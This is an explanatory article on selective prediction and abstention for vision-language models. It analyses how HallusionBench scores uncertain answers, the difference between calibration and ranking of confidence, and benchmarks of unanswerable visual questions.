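# Selective prediction and abstention on vision-language hallucination benchmarks

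## Hallucination, confidence and the option not to answer

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text in reply. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen and asked how many cups are on the table, it writes a number. Researchers call an assertion in the reply a hallucination if the image, or the facts the question concerns, do not support it. In selective prediction, the system may abstain, which means withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong. Users then get fewer answers, but a smaller share of those answers are wrong.

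*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes/no questions, many of them about images that people edited to make the familiar answer wrong. One item uses an optical illusion in which two yellow lines of equal length lie among converging lines, and most people see one as longer. When asked whether the lines had the same length, GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, answered yes and added that this was an optical illusion. In a second version of the figure, the bottom line really was longer, but GPT-4V again answered yes and explained the illusion. The paper records only text for these cases, with no confidence scores, but both replies begin with an unqualified "yes".

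Later models kept doing this for some time. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew pictures that resemble ten famous illusions but contain no trick. The leading models did worse when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, reporting an illusion in nearly all of them. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, first checked that five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could name six illusions and give the textbook question and answer for each. On versions that reversed the correct answer, the same models scored 23.74%. A model that could not compare lengths would score about 50% on a yes/no question, so a score that far below chance suggests the models were recalling the textbook answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, asked about each image twice, once with "same?" and once with "different?", and counted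 the image as correct only if both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on original illusions and 4.45% on inverted ones.

Models now measure much better than in the 2023 case, although the newest test does not repeat that case exactly. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 drawings in which one element really was 10% longer, larger or lighter. Sonnet chose correctly in 99 to 100% of calls, and Haiku in 77% without extended reasoning and 100% with it. But these drawings lacked the surrounding elements that produce the illusion. For four other figures, including the Kanizsa triangle, both models gave the illusion answer at least 90% of the time even when the drawings no longer produced the effect in people, so some answers still depend on recognising the figure.

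### How a yes/no answer comes about

In most such models, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical units (visual tokens), which a language model receives before the words of the question (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, *Grounded or Guessing?*, 2026). The language model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025) points out that "yes" and "no" are usually single tokens, so one pass through the model is enough to get the answer, and that common practice is to keep the more likely word and discard its probability. An evaluator who keeps the probability can use it as a confidence score without running the model again.

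If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", their probabilities depend only on the gap *d* between their logits. The likelier word gets 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A gap of a given size may come from the picture, the language model's training text, or both, and the probability is the same in each case.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested how image clarity and prior expectation affect a model's answer. One of their images shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. For eleven open models, they measured the margin, which is the logit of the answer the image supports minus the logit of the answer the model would give with no image. Blurring the image moved decisions towards the expected answer, as did a stronger expectation, and the two effects were additive on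 the logit scale. Blurring only the object that contradicted the expectation lowered the average margin by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. In a two-way choice, a drop of 1.91 would reduce the probability of the answer the image supports from 73% to 29%. However, clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items, which is far too little to predict whether a given answer will be right.

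Errors therefore have two broad sources: reliance on the language model's prior knowledge, which Guan and colleagues call language hallucination, and misreading of the image, which they somewhat confusingly call visual illusion. Their yellow-line example shows both. GPT-4V repeated the textbook answer. LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model, was wrong both when the lines matched and when they did not, so repeating the textbook answer cannot explain its errors.

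Separating these sources of error requires a comparison image. Sun and colleagues paired each illusion with a control that lacks the misleading surroundings. GPT-5's score fell by 87 points between original and altered illusions but by 44 points on the controls, so the familiar figure roughly doubled the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, fell from 74% to 11% on the controls, which contain no famous figure to recall, so its errors come mostly from poor perception. GPT-5 could evidently perceive more than its answers showed, because an instruction to ignore prior knowledge raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 points. The same instruction lowered its score on the original size illusions by 84 points.

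Which source matters more depends on the test. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 counted objects in edited images, 84.5% of its answers followed the prior and only 0.4% were wrong in some other way. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen model repeated the old count on 131 of 138 edited pictures whose originals it had counted correctly. By contrast, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that its own trained models' confident mistakes came mainly from misperceived or nonexistent visual details, with prior-driven shortcuts among the other causes. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the illusion case as the typical confident error.

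### Answering only above a threshold

Let *x* be an image together with a question, *f*(*x*) the model's answer, and *s*(*x*) a numerical confidence score for that answer. Given a chosen threshold *t*, the system returns *f*(*x*) if *s*(*x*) is at least *t* and abstains otherwise. The score may come from the model's own token probabilities or from a separate component. A model can also abstain without any outside rule by writing "I don't know".

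Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. Take a model facing 100 questions:

- Forced to answer everything, it gets 30 wrong: coverage 100%, risk 30%.
- With a threshold it answers 60 and gets 6 wrong: coverage 60%, risk 10%.

The threshold blocked 24 errors here, but also 16 correct answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual ways of posing the problem: maximize coverage under a limit on risk, or minimize risk while keeping a minimum coverage.

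Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but whether it lowers risk depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were random, risk would stay around 30% however few questions the system answered. If wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, which is conceivable when an edited image contradicts a strong expectation, a higher threshold would increase risk.

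### Calibration, ranking and the decision to abstain

People often conflate calibration, ranking and the decision to abstain when they call a model's confidence "good". Calibration is how well confidence scores match accuracy, so about eight in ten answers scored 80% should be right. Ranking, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues call discrimination, concerns only whether right answers score above wrong ones. The decision to abstain depends on the chosen threshold, the score below which the model does not answer.

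A confidence score can be badly calibrated and still rank every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. The right answers score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and the wrong ones 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. The model is badly overconfident, because its average confidence is 94.5% and its accuracy is 50%. Yet a threshold of 0.95 separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. If the model instead gave all ten answers a score of 0.50, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would be useless for choosing which questions to answer.

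For the same reason, repairing calibration need not help with abstention. Standard repairs rescale the scores, and *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes that any strictly monotonic transformation preserves their order. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) left out temperature scaling, a popular repair that divides all logits by one constant, on the ground that it does not change the ranking. This is exactly true for yes/no answers, but the order can shift somewhat when there are more than two options.

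On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark that includes questions about images, GPT-4.1 stated an average confidence of 96.76%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 48 points on average. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, stated an average confidence of 56.72%, and its average gap was 18 points. GPT-4.1 was plainly overconfident, but these calibration figures don't show how well its confidence scores would separate right answers from wrong ones.

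Averages can also hide a difference in calibration between "yes" and "no" questions. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 yes/no questions about dialogues between two people with different maps. When the model saw both maps, its calibration error was 0.094 where the true answer was "yes" and 0.403 where it was "no", with a mean confidence of 0.91 overall. The larger error is the more relevant one for a benchmark that edits images to turn a "yes" into a "no".

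The threshold for answering depends on how much harm errors do, which cannot be determined from the confidence score. Whitehead and colleagues consider blind and partially sighted users, who often cannot check an answer against the image and may act on it. A wrong answer can do them much more harm than no answer.

A model that abstains the right number of times can still abstain on the wrong questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

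### Where the idea comes from

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the reject option to work by Chow in 1957, though the usual reference is Chow's 1970 paper on the best threshold for rejecting an input. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *r*, a system that is right with probability *p* should answer when 1 − *p* is no more than *r*. Applying this rule requires a known rejection penalty and a calibrated estimate of *p*.

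El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) thought the penalty for a rejection was too hard to specify in many applications, so they studied the trade-off between risk and coverage directly, as *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts. This requires only a ranking of predictions by confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended the approach to deep networks with a method that lets the user set the risk. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from the network's five best guesses 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

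In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues published the first full study of selective prediction in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images. The best models of the day exceeded 70% accuracy on VQA v2, a standard test set. But when they used their own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of them while keeping the risk, or error rate on answered questions, to 1%. Adding a selector, a separate component trained to predict whether an answer is correct, raised one model's coverage (the share of questions it answered) from 6.8% to 15.6% at the same risk.

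### What forced-answer accuracy hides

Forced-answer accuracy, measured when a model must answer every question, does not show whether the model's confidence scores separate its errors from its correct answers. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, so their accuracy is the same. The first gives its 30 errors the lowest confidence scores, so a threshold can remove them all and leave the 70 correct answers. The second scores its errors no differently from its correct answers, so a threshold can bring its risk (the error rate among answered questions) below 30% only by luck.

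In real results, too, models with the same average accuracy can fail on different images. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.09% on illusion images. Almost all of GPT-5's failures were on the inverted figures, while Haiku's were spread evenly over both kinds (45.52% correct on originals, 50.66% on inverted ones). A selector that could detect inverted figures would remove most of GPT-5's errors but do little for Haiku. Accuracy also gives full credit for correct answers reached without using the image, a possibility that Khanmohammadi and colleagues stress.

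Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence can be insensitive to its own account of an image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) replaced the visual part of a model's written reasoning with something qualitatively different, and the stated confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases. Training with *VL-Calibration*, a method that aims to ground confidence in what the model sees, made confidence less sensitive to the visual account, and it hardly changed in 82 to 90% of cases.

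Abstaining for lack of evidence is also different from refusing a harmful request. A model that refuses to read out the number on a photographed bank card may be able to read every digit but withhold them because someone could misuse them, whereas a model that declines to compare two blurred lines does so because the image doesn't provide enough evidence. When no one could answer a question from the image given, every model should abstain. Both kinds of reply may use the same words, such as "I can't help with that", so an evaluator who sorts them by wording alone will mix the two. Refusals lower coverage like any other withheld answer, but they depend on the topic of the request rather than the chance of error, so there is no reason to expect them to lower risk, and they need to be counted separately.

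## What HallusionBench asks and how it scores an uncertain answer

HallusionBench scores are close to forced-answer accuracy. The original grading rules give a model credit for saying it does not know, but only on questions without an image. This limits what an evaluator can learn about abstention from the benchmark.

### Images, edits and questions

Guan and colleagues collected 165 images and made another 181 by editing, for a total of 346. Some edits flip an image, mask part of it or reverse a sequence of frames. Others change a colour, an object or a few characters (for example, making π begin 3.1615). Each of the 1,129 questions has a reference answer of "yes" or "no".

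| Kind of question | No image | Original image | Edited image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-dependent | 0 | 277 | 314 | 591 |
| Visual-supplement | 178 | 170 | 190 | 538 |
| All | 178 | 447 | 504 | 1,129 |

A visual-dependent question has no definite answer without the image. One example is whether the right orange circle is the same size as the left one. These questions cover illusions, geometry, posters and short sequences of frames. In one sequence, Homer Simpson disappears into the bushes, and in the edited version the frames run backwards. GPT-4V said he was disappearing in both versions.

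A visual-supplement question can be answered without an image, but the chart, table, map or text in the image adds to that answer or overrides it. HallusionBench includes no-image versions of only these questions.

HallusionBench has 455 groups, each made up of the same question asked with different images. The table lists 277 visual-dependent questions with an original image and 178 visual-supplement questions with no image. These add up to 455, which suggests that each group contains one such question. The paper calls the groups control pairs, but some have three or more members, and the average is about 2.5.

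### One question with three inputs

One of the map questions is whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. With no image, the correct answer is no. GPT-4V got this right and gave the land area of both states.

With an ordinary map, the answer is still no. A model can get that answer by reading the map or from memory, and a correct reply doesn't show which it used.

For the edited version, Guan and colleagues swapped the two states and asked whether New Mexico was larger than Texas "on the map". The correct answer was now yes, but GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both answered no and cited the map. An answer that cites the image is therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

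Many visual-supplement questions are much harder to answer from memory. One question is whether Hong Kong was the leading importer of gold, silverware and jewelry in 2018, and the reference answer is no. Without an image, GPT-4V was suitably cautious and replied that answering would require that year's trade statistics. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes and gave an import value of US$157.4 billion. Given a chart showing Switzerland in first place, both models incorrectly answered yes.

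### The grader and its labels

Models may answer in free text, so Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the replies. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, but not the image. They told it to write "correct" if the reply did not conflict with the reference, "incorrect" if it did, and "unclear" if the reply did not give a clear answer. The grades varied between runs even at temperature 0, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible, so the team graded everything three times and averaged the scores.

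These instructions handle uncertain replies poorly. "I can't tell from this picture" does not conflict with a reference answer of "no", so a grader that follows the first instruction literally could mark it correct. The label "unclear" also groups together abstentions for lack of evidence, refusals, and replies that never reach a yes or no.

HallusionBench scores a hedged answer the same way as a confident one if it commits to yes or no. For example, GPT-4V was shown the logo of the Chinese brand Qiaodan and asked whether it was the Air Jordan logo. It said yes and that the image "resembles" that logo. The paper interprets "resembles" as a sign of uncertainty, but the answer still counts as wrong because GPT-4V said yes. A confidence score might have ranked this answer below GPT-4V's firmer ones, but the benchmark's three labels cannot record that difference.

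### Three ways to count correct answers

Each grade becomes a number *b*(*I*, *q*) for image *I* and question *q*, which is 1 if the answer counts as correct and 0 if it does not. The paper computes three accuracies from these numbers:

- aAcc (all accuracy) = the sum of *b*(*I*, *q*) over all questions / 1,129
- fAcc (figure accuracy) = the number of figures with *b*(*I*, *q*) = 1 for every question about them / 346
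- qAcc (question-pair accuracy) = the number of question groups with *b*(*I*, *q*) = 1 for every version / 455

The paper writes the denominators as set sizes, and the values that reproduce its percentages are 346 figures for fAcc and 455 groups for qAcc. When people graded GPT-4V's answers, it scored 67.58% on aAcc (763 questions), 44.22% on fAcc (153 figures) and 31.42% on qAcc (143 groups).

Figure accuracy measures whether a model's answers about one image are consistent. Suppose an image shows two line segments, and three separate questions ask whether the left one is longer than, shorter than or equal to the right one. A model that answers no to all three gets two right without looking at the image, but it fails the figure because one answer is wrong.

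Question-pair accuracy (qAcc) measures whether a model's answer changes when the image does. If an edit to the image reverses the correct answer, a model that gives the textbook answer both times gets half the points on aAcc and none on qAcc. This makes qAcc the best of the three metrics for detecting answers from memory. It also penalizes abstention the most.

### What happens to an unclear answer

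Guan and colleagues set *b* to 1 for an unclear answer if there is no image, and to 0 if there is one. Their reason is that the benchmark is about hallucination and illusion, not the extent of a model's knowledge. A model that responds that it has not memorised trade figures for 2018 has not hallucinated. If the model is given a chart, it has the evidence it needs, so they give an unclear answer no credit.

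This rule is sensible for the benchmark's purpose, but it has odd consequences for abstention. Let *p* be the probability that a model's best guess is right. On a question with an image, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns nothing. Without an image, guessing still earns *p* on average, but declining earns a full point. The best policy is therefore to answer every question that has an image and decline every question that doesn't, regardless of how confident the model is.

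A model that cannot process images could follow this policy. If it guessed yes or no at random on the 951 image questions and declined the other 178, it would average 57.9% on aAcc, compared with 50% for guessing on every question. It would get a full point for declining to say whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, which is a false abstention because the question can be answered without a map.

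A model that always says "uncertain" gets 178 of 1,129 points, or 15.8%, on aAcc. It gets 0% on fAcc because every figure is an image, and 0% on qAcc because every group includes at least one version with an image.

A single abstention also lowers the grouped measures, qAcc and fAcc, more than it lowers aAcc. Suppose a model answers correctly about New Mexico without an image and with the ordinary map, but replies that it can't read the edited one. It then fails the whole group, just as it would with a wrong answer. If the model would otherwise have passed everything, this one reply lowers aAcc by 0.09 percentage points, qAcc by 0.22 and fAcc by 0.29. A model that is right whenever it answers but declines 10% of image questions at random would pass only 73% of the figures that have three questions.

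The next table compares three hypothetical systems on the 951 image questions. All three use the same model, which gets 700 right and 251 wrong when it has to answer every question. The second system withholds 200 of the wrong answers, and the third withholds 200 answers at random.

| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld | aAcc | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 700 | 251 | 0 | 73.6% | 100% | 26.4% |
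| Withholds 200 errors | 700 | 51 | 200 | 73.6% | 79.0% | 6.8% |
| Withholds 200 at random | 553 | 198 | 200 | 58.1% | 79.0% | 26.4% |

The second system is far safer than the first, but both get the same official score. Answering "uncertain" instead of giving a wrong answer doesn't change the score, but it loses a point if the answer would have been correct. In practice, almost any abstention rule blocks some correct answers, so a system that abstains will usually score below the same model without the rule. The official score doesn't measure selective prediction, so it gives an evaluator no reason to choose the second system over the first.

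### Bias tests and the diagnosis of failures

Guan and colleagues also test whether a model tends to say yes regardless of the question. They use two quantities:

- *d* = (the number of "yes" replies − the number of "yes" reference answers) / 1,129
- *r* = the share of answers scored as wrong in which the model said "yes"

An unbiased model should have *d* near 0 and *r* near 0.5. When people graded the answers, GPT-4V had a *d* of 0.066 and an *r* of 0.60. LLaVA-1.5 had 0.27 and 0.76, so it said yes far too often. InstructBLIP, another open model, leaned towards no, with −0.13 and 0.38 when GPT-4 graded the answers.

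The paper's random baseline has a *d* of 0.08. If that baseline answered "yes" half the time, then about 42% of the reference answers are "yes". A model that always answered "no" would therefore score about 58% on aAcc, well above the scores of 13 of the 15 models in the paper, which is a good reason not to rely on aAcc alone.

Abstention distorts both tests because a withheld answer does not count as a "yes". A model that always answered "uncertain" would have a *d* of about −0.42 and an *r* of 0, which would indicate an extreme bias towards "no" even though the model never answered "no".

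The paper then assigns each failed pair to a cause by comparing the answers to its two versions. For a visual-dependent question, the first version has the original image:

- If the first answer is wrong or unclear, the diagnosis is visual illusion, or misreading.
- If the first answer is right and the model wrongly repeats it for the edited image, the diagnosis is language hallucination, or reliance on prior knowledge.
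- If the first answer is right and the second is unclear, or wrong in a different way, the diagnosis is again visual illusion.

The first version of a visual-supplement question has no image. Without a map, GPT-4V correctly said that Delaware is the farthest north of four US states, then gave the same answer for a map edited to swap Delaware and Arizona. This counts as language hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 answered North Carolina without a map and Delaware with the edited map. Both answers were wrong and they differed, so the diagnosis is mixed. If its second answer had been right, the diagnosis would have been language hallucination, because the only error would have come without an image.

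In the human grading of GPT-4V, 46% of failures were visual illusion, 22% language hallucination and 32% mixed or uncertain. These shares are only a rough guide to the cause, because a model can misread an edited image and happen to give the textbook answer, which the procedure would classify as language hallucination.

HallusionBench's diagnosis of failures handles abstention poorly because it can label an uncertain answer a visual illusion. When Guan and colleagues asked whether a vertical line was as long as a horizontal one, GPT-4V was right about the original image and uncertain about the edited one, and the failure was diagnosed as visual illusion. But a model that answers "uncertain" because it can't make out a length hasn't misread the image, and the designer of a deployed system may want this behaviour. If a model always answered "uncertain", 100% of its failures would be diagnosed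 as visual illusion. An evaluator should remove uncertain answers before comparing the share of failures under each diagnosis between a cautious model and one that rarely abstains.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first results were poor. Guan and colleagues tested 15 models, of which these are some of the best known:

| Model and grader | aAcc | fAcc | qAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, graded by people | 67.58% | 44.22% | 31.42% |
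| GPT-4V, graded by GPT-4 | 65.28% | 39.88% | 28.79% |
| Claude 3, graded by GPT-4 | 56.86% | 28.61% | 21.76% |
| LLaVA-1.5, graded by GPT-4 | 46.94% | 24.86% | 10.55% |
| Gemini Pro Vision, graded by GPT-4 | 36.85% | 8.67% | 7.69% |
| Random choice | 45.96% | 18.21% | 15.60% |

Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 beat random choice on qAcc. GPT-4V scored 79.56% with human grading on the questions the paper calls easy, but only 38.37% on the hard ones, which use edited images. The hard-question score is below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

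The random baseline's aAcc of 45.96% is unusually low, since a fair coin would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Its qAcc of 15.60% is probably somewhat low too.

Gemini Pro Vision's score of 36.85% is also well below what guessing would give. The model may have been wrong more often than chance, or it may have given many unclear answers to questions with images, each of which scored zero. These are very different failures for abstention research, and the published averages do not separate them.

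The two gradings of GPT-4V differ by 2.3 points on aAcc and 4.3 points on fAcc. HallusionBench calls the difference negligible, which is reasonable when comparing GPT-4V with LLaVA-1.5, but 4.3 points is more than the gap between many recent models.

Some early scores come from a smaller October 2023 release, which the HallusionBench data page lists with 254 questions on 69 figures. These scores are not comparable with those in the table.

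### Scores in 2026

Developers now report scores of around 70. The fullest comparison is in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the company's release report of February 2026. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-27B*, a repost of the developer's model card, covers a medium-sized model, and a card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, covers the small ones. Together they give these figures, among others:

| Model | HallusionBench score |
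|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 58.4 |

The table shows where scores stood in early 2026. Stronger models were available by late in the year, and Qwen alone has since released the 3.6 and 3.8 series.

None of the three reports states which measure it uses. If 70 is an aAcc, the field has gained only two or three points since GPT-4V's 67.58% in 2023. If it is a qAcc, the score has more than doubled from 31.42%. If it is the mean of all three measures, it is a gain of about 22 points over GPT-4V's 47.7%. The aAcc reading seems unlikely given how much these models have improved on other visual tests, but that is a guess. The 2026 scores don't belong on the same chart as the 2023 ones unless the measure is known.

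The ranking is also hard to interpret. A model with 9 billion parameters scores within about two points of one with 397 billion, and above Gemini 3 Pro. If the scores are accuracies on 951 questions, sampling error alone is about three points either way. The error is smaller when two models are compared on the same questions, but differences of a point or two still mean little. The lower scores of the Claude and GPT models could come from more wrong answers or from more replies that decline to choose, since both would lose the same number of points.

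By default, the EvalScope toolkit runs only the 951 HallusionBench questions that come with an image, which leaves out the questions on which "uncertain" could earn a point. It also ends each prompt with an instruction to answer YES or NO without an explanation, so the model has no option to answer "uncertain".

Another toolkit, VLMEvalKit, uses a language model to extract the answer if the user has supplied an API key for one, according to its *Quickstart*. Otherwise, it searches the reply for words such as "Yes" and "No", so a reply like "No, I can't tell from this image" could count as a plain "no".

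Research papers also vary in their scoring. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) follows the official protocol with GPT-4 as the grader. *DreamRealm* (2026) reports aAcc and fAcc on the image questions but not qAcc, the measure that best detects answers from memory.

The choice of subset can change a score by several points even if the model's vision stays the same. Suppose a model has an aAcc of 80% on the image questions alone. On the full set, its aAcc is 83.2% if it declines every question without an image, and 76.9% if it answers those questions and gets 60% of them right. Dropping the questions without images also makes qAcc easier, because every visual-supplement group loses a member. There are 76 chart groups but only 130 chart questions with an image, so at least 22 of these groups shrink to a single question, and for them qAcc is the same as ordinary accuracy.

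### Turning it into a test of selective prediction

An evaluator can still use the HallusionBench questions to study abstention, but will probably have to run the models again. Stanford's AIMS project hosts answers by 253 test subjects to 951 items from Guan and colleagues' HallusionBench, marked only as correct or incorrect. These records have no confidence scores and don't distinguish withheld answers from wrong ones.

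The new run should record a yes/no answer and a confidence score for every question. For an open model, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are enough to start with. Because the model has answered every question, the evaluator can afterwards calculate coverage and risk at any threshold.

If the model can also decline in words, measuring this requires a separate run with a prompt that allows it. The results should keep "unclear" as a separate label, preferably divided into replies that decline for lack of evidence, replies that refuse because of the topic, and replies that nobody can interpret. Otherwise, a model that writes confusing answers will look like one that declines when it lacks evidence.

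The grouped measures also need a small change. One option is to report coverage, the share of groups in which the system answers every version, and accuracy, the share of those groups it gets entirely right. A single abstention then no longer looks like an inconsistency. Both belong next to the ordinary qAcc, because a system could otherwise score well by answering only the easiest groups.

Results for the 178 questions without an image should be reported separately. The dataset gives each a yes/no answer but does not mark which ones a well-informed person could answer from memory. Evaluators would have to add that label to count declining as correct on the Hong Kong question and as a false abstention on the New Mexico one.

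Each of the 951 image questions has a definite reference answer, so declining is never correct. These questions can test whether a system withholds answers it would have got wrong, but not whether it detects when an image lacks the evidence needed to answer.

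## Choosing test questions on which abstaining is right

On questions with a definite answer, like HallusionBench's image questions, abstaining helps only if the model would have been wrong, so the correct decision differs between models. When the image doesn't contain the answer, every model should abstain. A test with only one of these kinds of question can make a system look much better at abstaining than it is.

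### One photograph, two questions

Suppose a photograph shows three cups on a kitchen table and a closed cupboard on the wall. An evaluator asks a model how many cups are on the table and how many plates are in the cupboard, and the model replies "I don't know" to both.

Abstaining on the question about the plates is right for any model, because nobody can see into the cupboard and any number would be a guess, even if it happened to be correct. Abstaining on the question about the cups is harder to judge, because it would have lost a correct answer if the model would otherwise have said three, but prevented an error if it would have said four.

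An evaluator can credit a model for abstaining whenever its own answer would have been wrong (a model-relative standard), or only when no one could answer the question from the image and text (an input-relative standard).

| Question | What the model would have answered | Model-relative credit for "I don't know" | Input-relative credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cups? | Three | No | No |
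| How many cups? | Four | Yes | No |
| How many plates? | Any number | Yes | Yes |

The standards disagree only when the model would have miscounted the cups. Both are reasonable for different purposes. A threshold set for a particular model should block that model's errors, whatever their cause, but checking whether a system notices a failed upload or the wrong photograph requires questions that nobody could answer.

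The model-relative standard requires the evaluator to collect the answers that each new model would have given if forced to answer. The input-relative standard requires only one label per question, which stays valid as models improve.

### Answerable questions that provoke errors

POPE and AMBER, like HallusionBench's image questions, contain answerable questions that can mislead models. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes POPE as a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present in an image. Its standard version has 3,000 questions about 500 photographs, and half of the correct answers are "yes". The absent objects are picked in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. The last group is usually the hardest, and an example is a question about a fork in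 a photograph of a table laid without one.

AMBER has 1,004 images, more than 14,000 yes/no questions, and a task in which the model describes the image freely. The questions cover existence, attributes and relations, according to *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). In the description task, a model can avoid hallucinating by mentioning very little, so AMBER also measures how many of the annotated objects a description covers. This measure plays much the same role as coverage in selective prediction.

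A question about an object missing from the image can still have a correct answer. If a photograph contains no dog, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", and "I can't tell" is a false abstention. But "What colour is the dog?" has no correct answer for that photograph, and a good reply points out that there is no dog.

On benchmarks where every question is answerable, the number of cases where abstaining is right shrinks as models improve. A model that answers 95% of 3,000 POPE questions correctly makes only 150 errors for a confidence score to detect. The error count is worth checking before drawing strong conclusions from a difference between two abstention methods.

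### Questions that the image cannot answer

VizWiz is the most natural source of unanswerable questions, because blind people took its photographs and asked questions about them. It has about 31,000 questions, and the crowd workers who answered them could mark a question as unanswerable. Often the photograph is blurred or misses the object the question is about. A weakness, which Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNK-VQA*, is that many of these images have so little to do with the question that a model can spot the mismatch from superficial cues.

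UNK-VQA makes the mismatch between question and image subtler. It alters about 10,000 items from VQA v2, each in one of five ways: replacing a noun in the question (such as "bridge" with "tunnel"), negating the question, swapping in a similar image, masking the relevant object, or covering that object with another part of the picture. It leaves out yes/no questions because reversing the meaning of one often just reverses its answer.

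These changes do not reliably make a question unanswerable, so at least three crowd workers judged each item and the majority decided. Among the items that workers still considered answerable, 35.7% kept their original answer. Workers most often called an item unanswerable because it was unclear, so UNK-VQA partly tests whether a model notices confusing questions, as well as missing visual evidence.

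Models did poorly on this benchmark at first. GPT-4V correctly judged whether a question was answerable for 58 of 100 questions, when random guessing would get about 50. The newest results come from *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLaVA-1.6, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, on a multiple-choice version with "unanswerable" as one of the options. The model got 37.5% of the answerable questions right and chose "unanswerable" for 33.2% of the unanswerable ones.

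Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, altered multiple-choice questions from a general test called MMBench to make MM-UPD. It has 2,095 unsolvable questions of three kinds, each with an ordinary version for comparison. The table gives the size of each group and the scores that Hasanov and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.6 before trying to improve them:

| What makes the question unsolvable | Questions | Ordinary version right | Unsolvable version right | Both right |
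|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 820 | 81.1% | 32.3% | 24.6% |
| The options belong to another question | 919 | 78.8% | 65.3% | 37.2% |
| The image belongs to another question | 356 | 76.3% | 78.1% | 53.4% |

The model detected a wrong image far more often than a missing option, so an average over the three groups would depend heavily on their sizes. The last column, which Miyai and colleagues call dual accuracy, is the most useful because it gives no credit for declining everything. The reported 37.2% must come from a stricter rule or a different set of questions, because if 78.8% and 65.3% came from the same pairs under the same rule, the model would have been right on both questions in at least 44.1% of the pairs.

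Some of these items are also unanswerable only in a narrow sense. If a picture shows a red car and the options are blue, green and white, the answer is in the image but not among the options. Miyai and colleagues accept "none of the above" or "I cannot answer", but they also give credit to a model that names the missing option, so a model can score well on these items without abstaining. For this reason, *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) used only the mismatched images from MM-UPD and left out both kinds of item with faulty options. An evaluator interested in visual evidence should do the same, or at least report the groups separately.

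TUBench (He et al., 2024) mixes answerable and unanswerable questions about code screenshots, photographs, geometry diagrams and tables. The diagrams and tables are useful additions because a single missing value can make a problem unsolvable while everything else looks normal.

MoHoBench has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, and all of the questions are meant to be unanswerable. Zhu, Duan and colleagues, in *MoHoBench*, had vision-language models write questions of four types:

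- Context-dependent (3,122 questions): why elephants are gathering near the water at this time.
- False premise (2,623): how the elephants keep warm in a blizzard that the image does not show.
- Subjective or philosophical (3,983): whether the photograph evokes the interconnectedness of living beings.
- Vague (2,430): what colour "the thing behind them" is.

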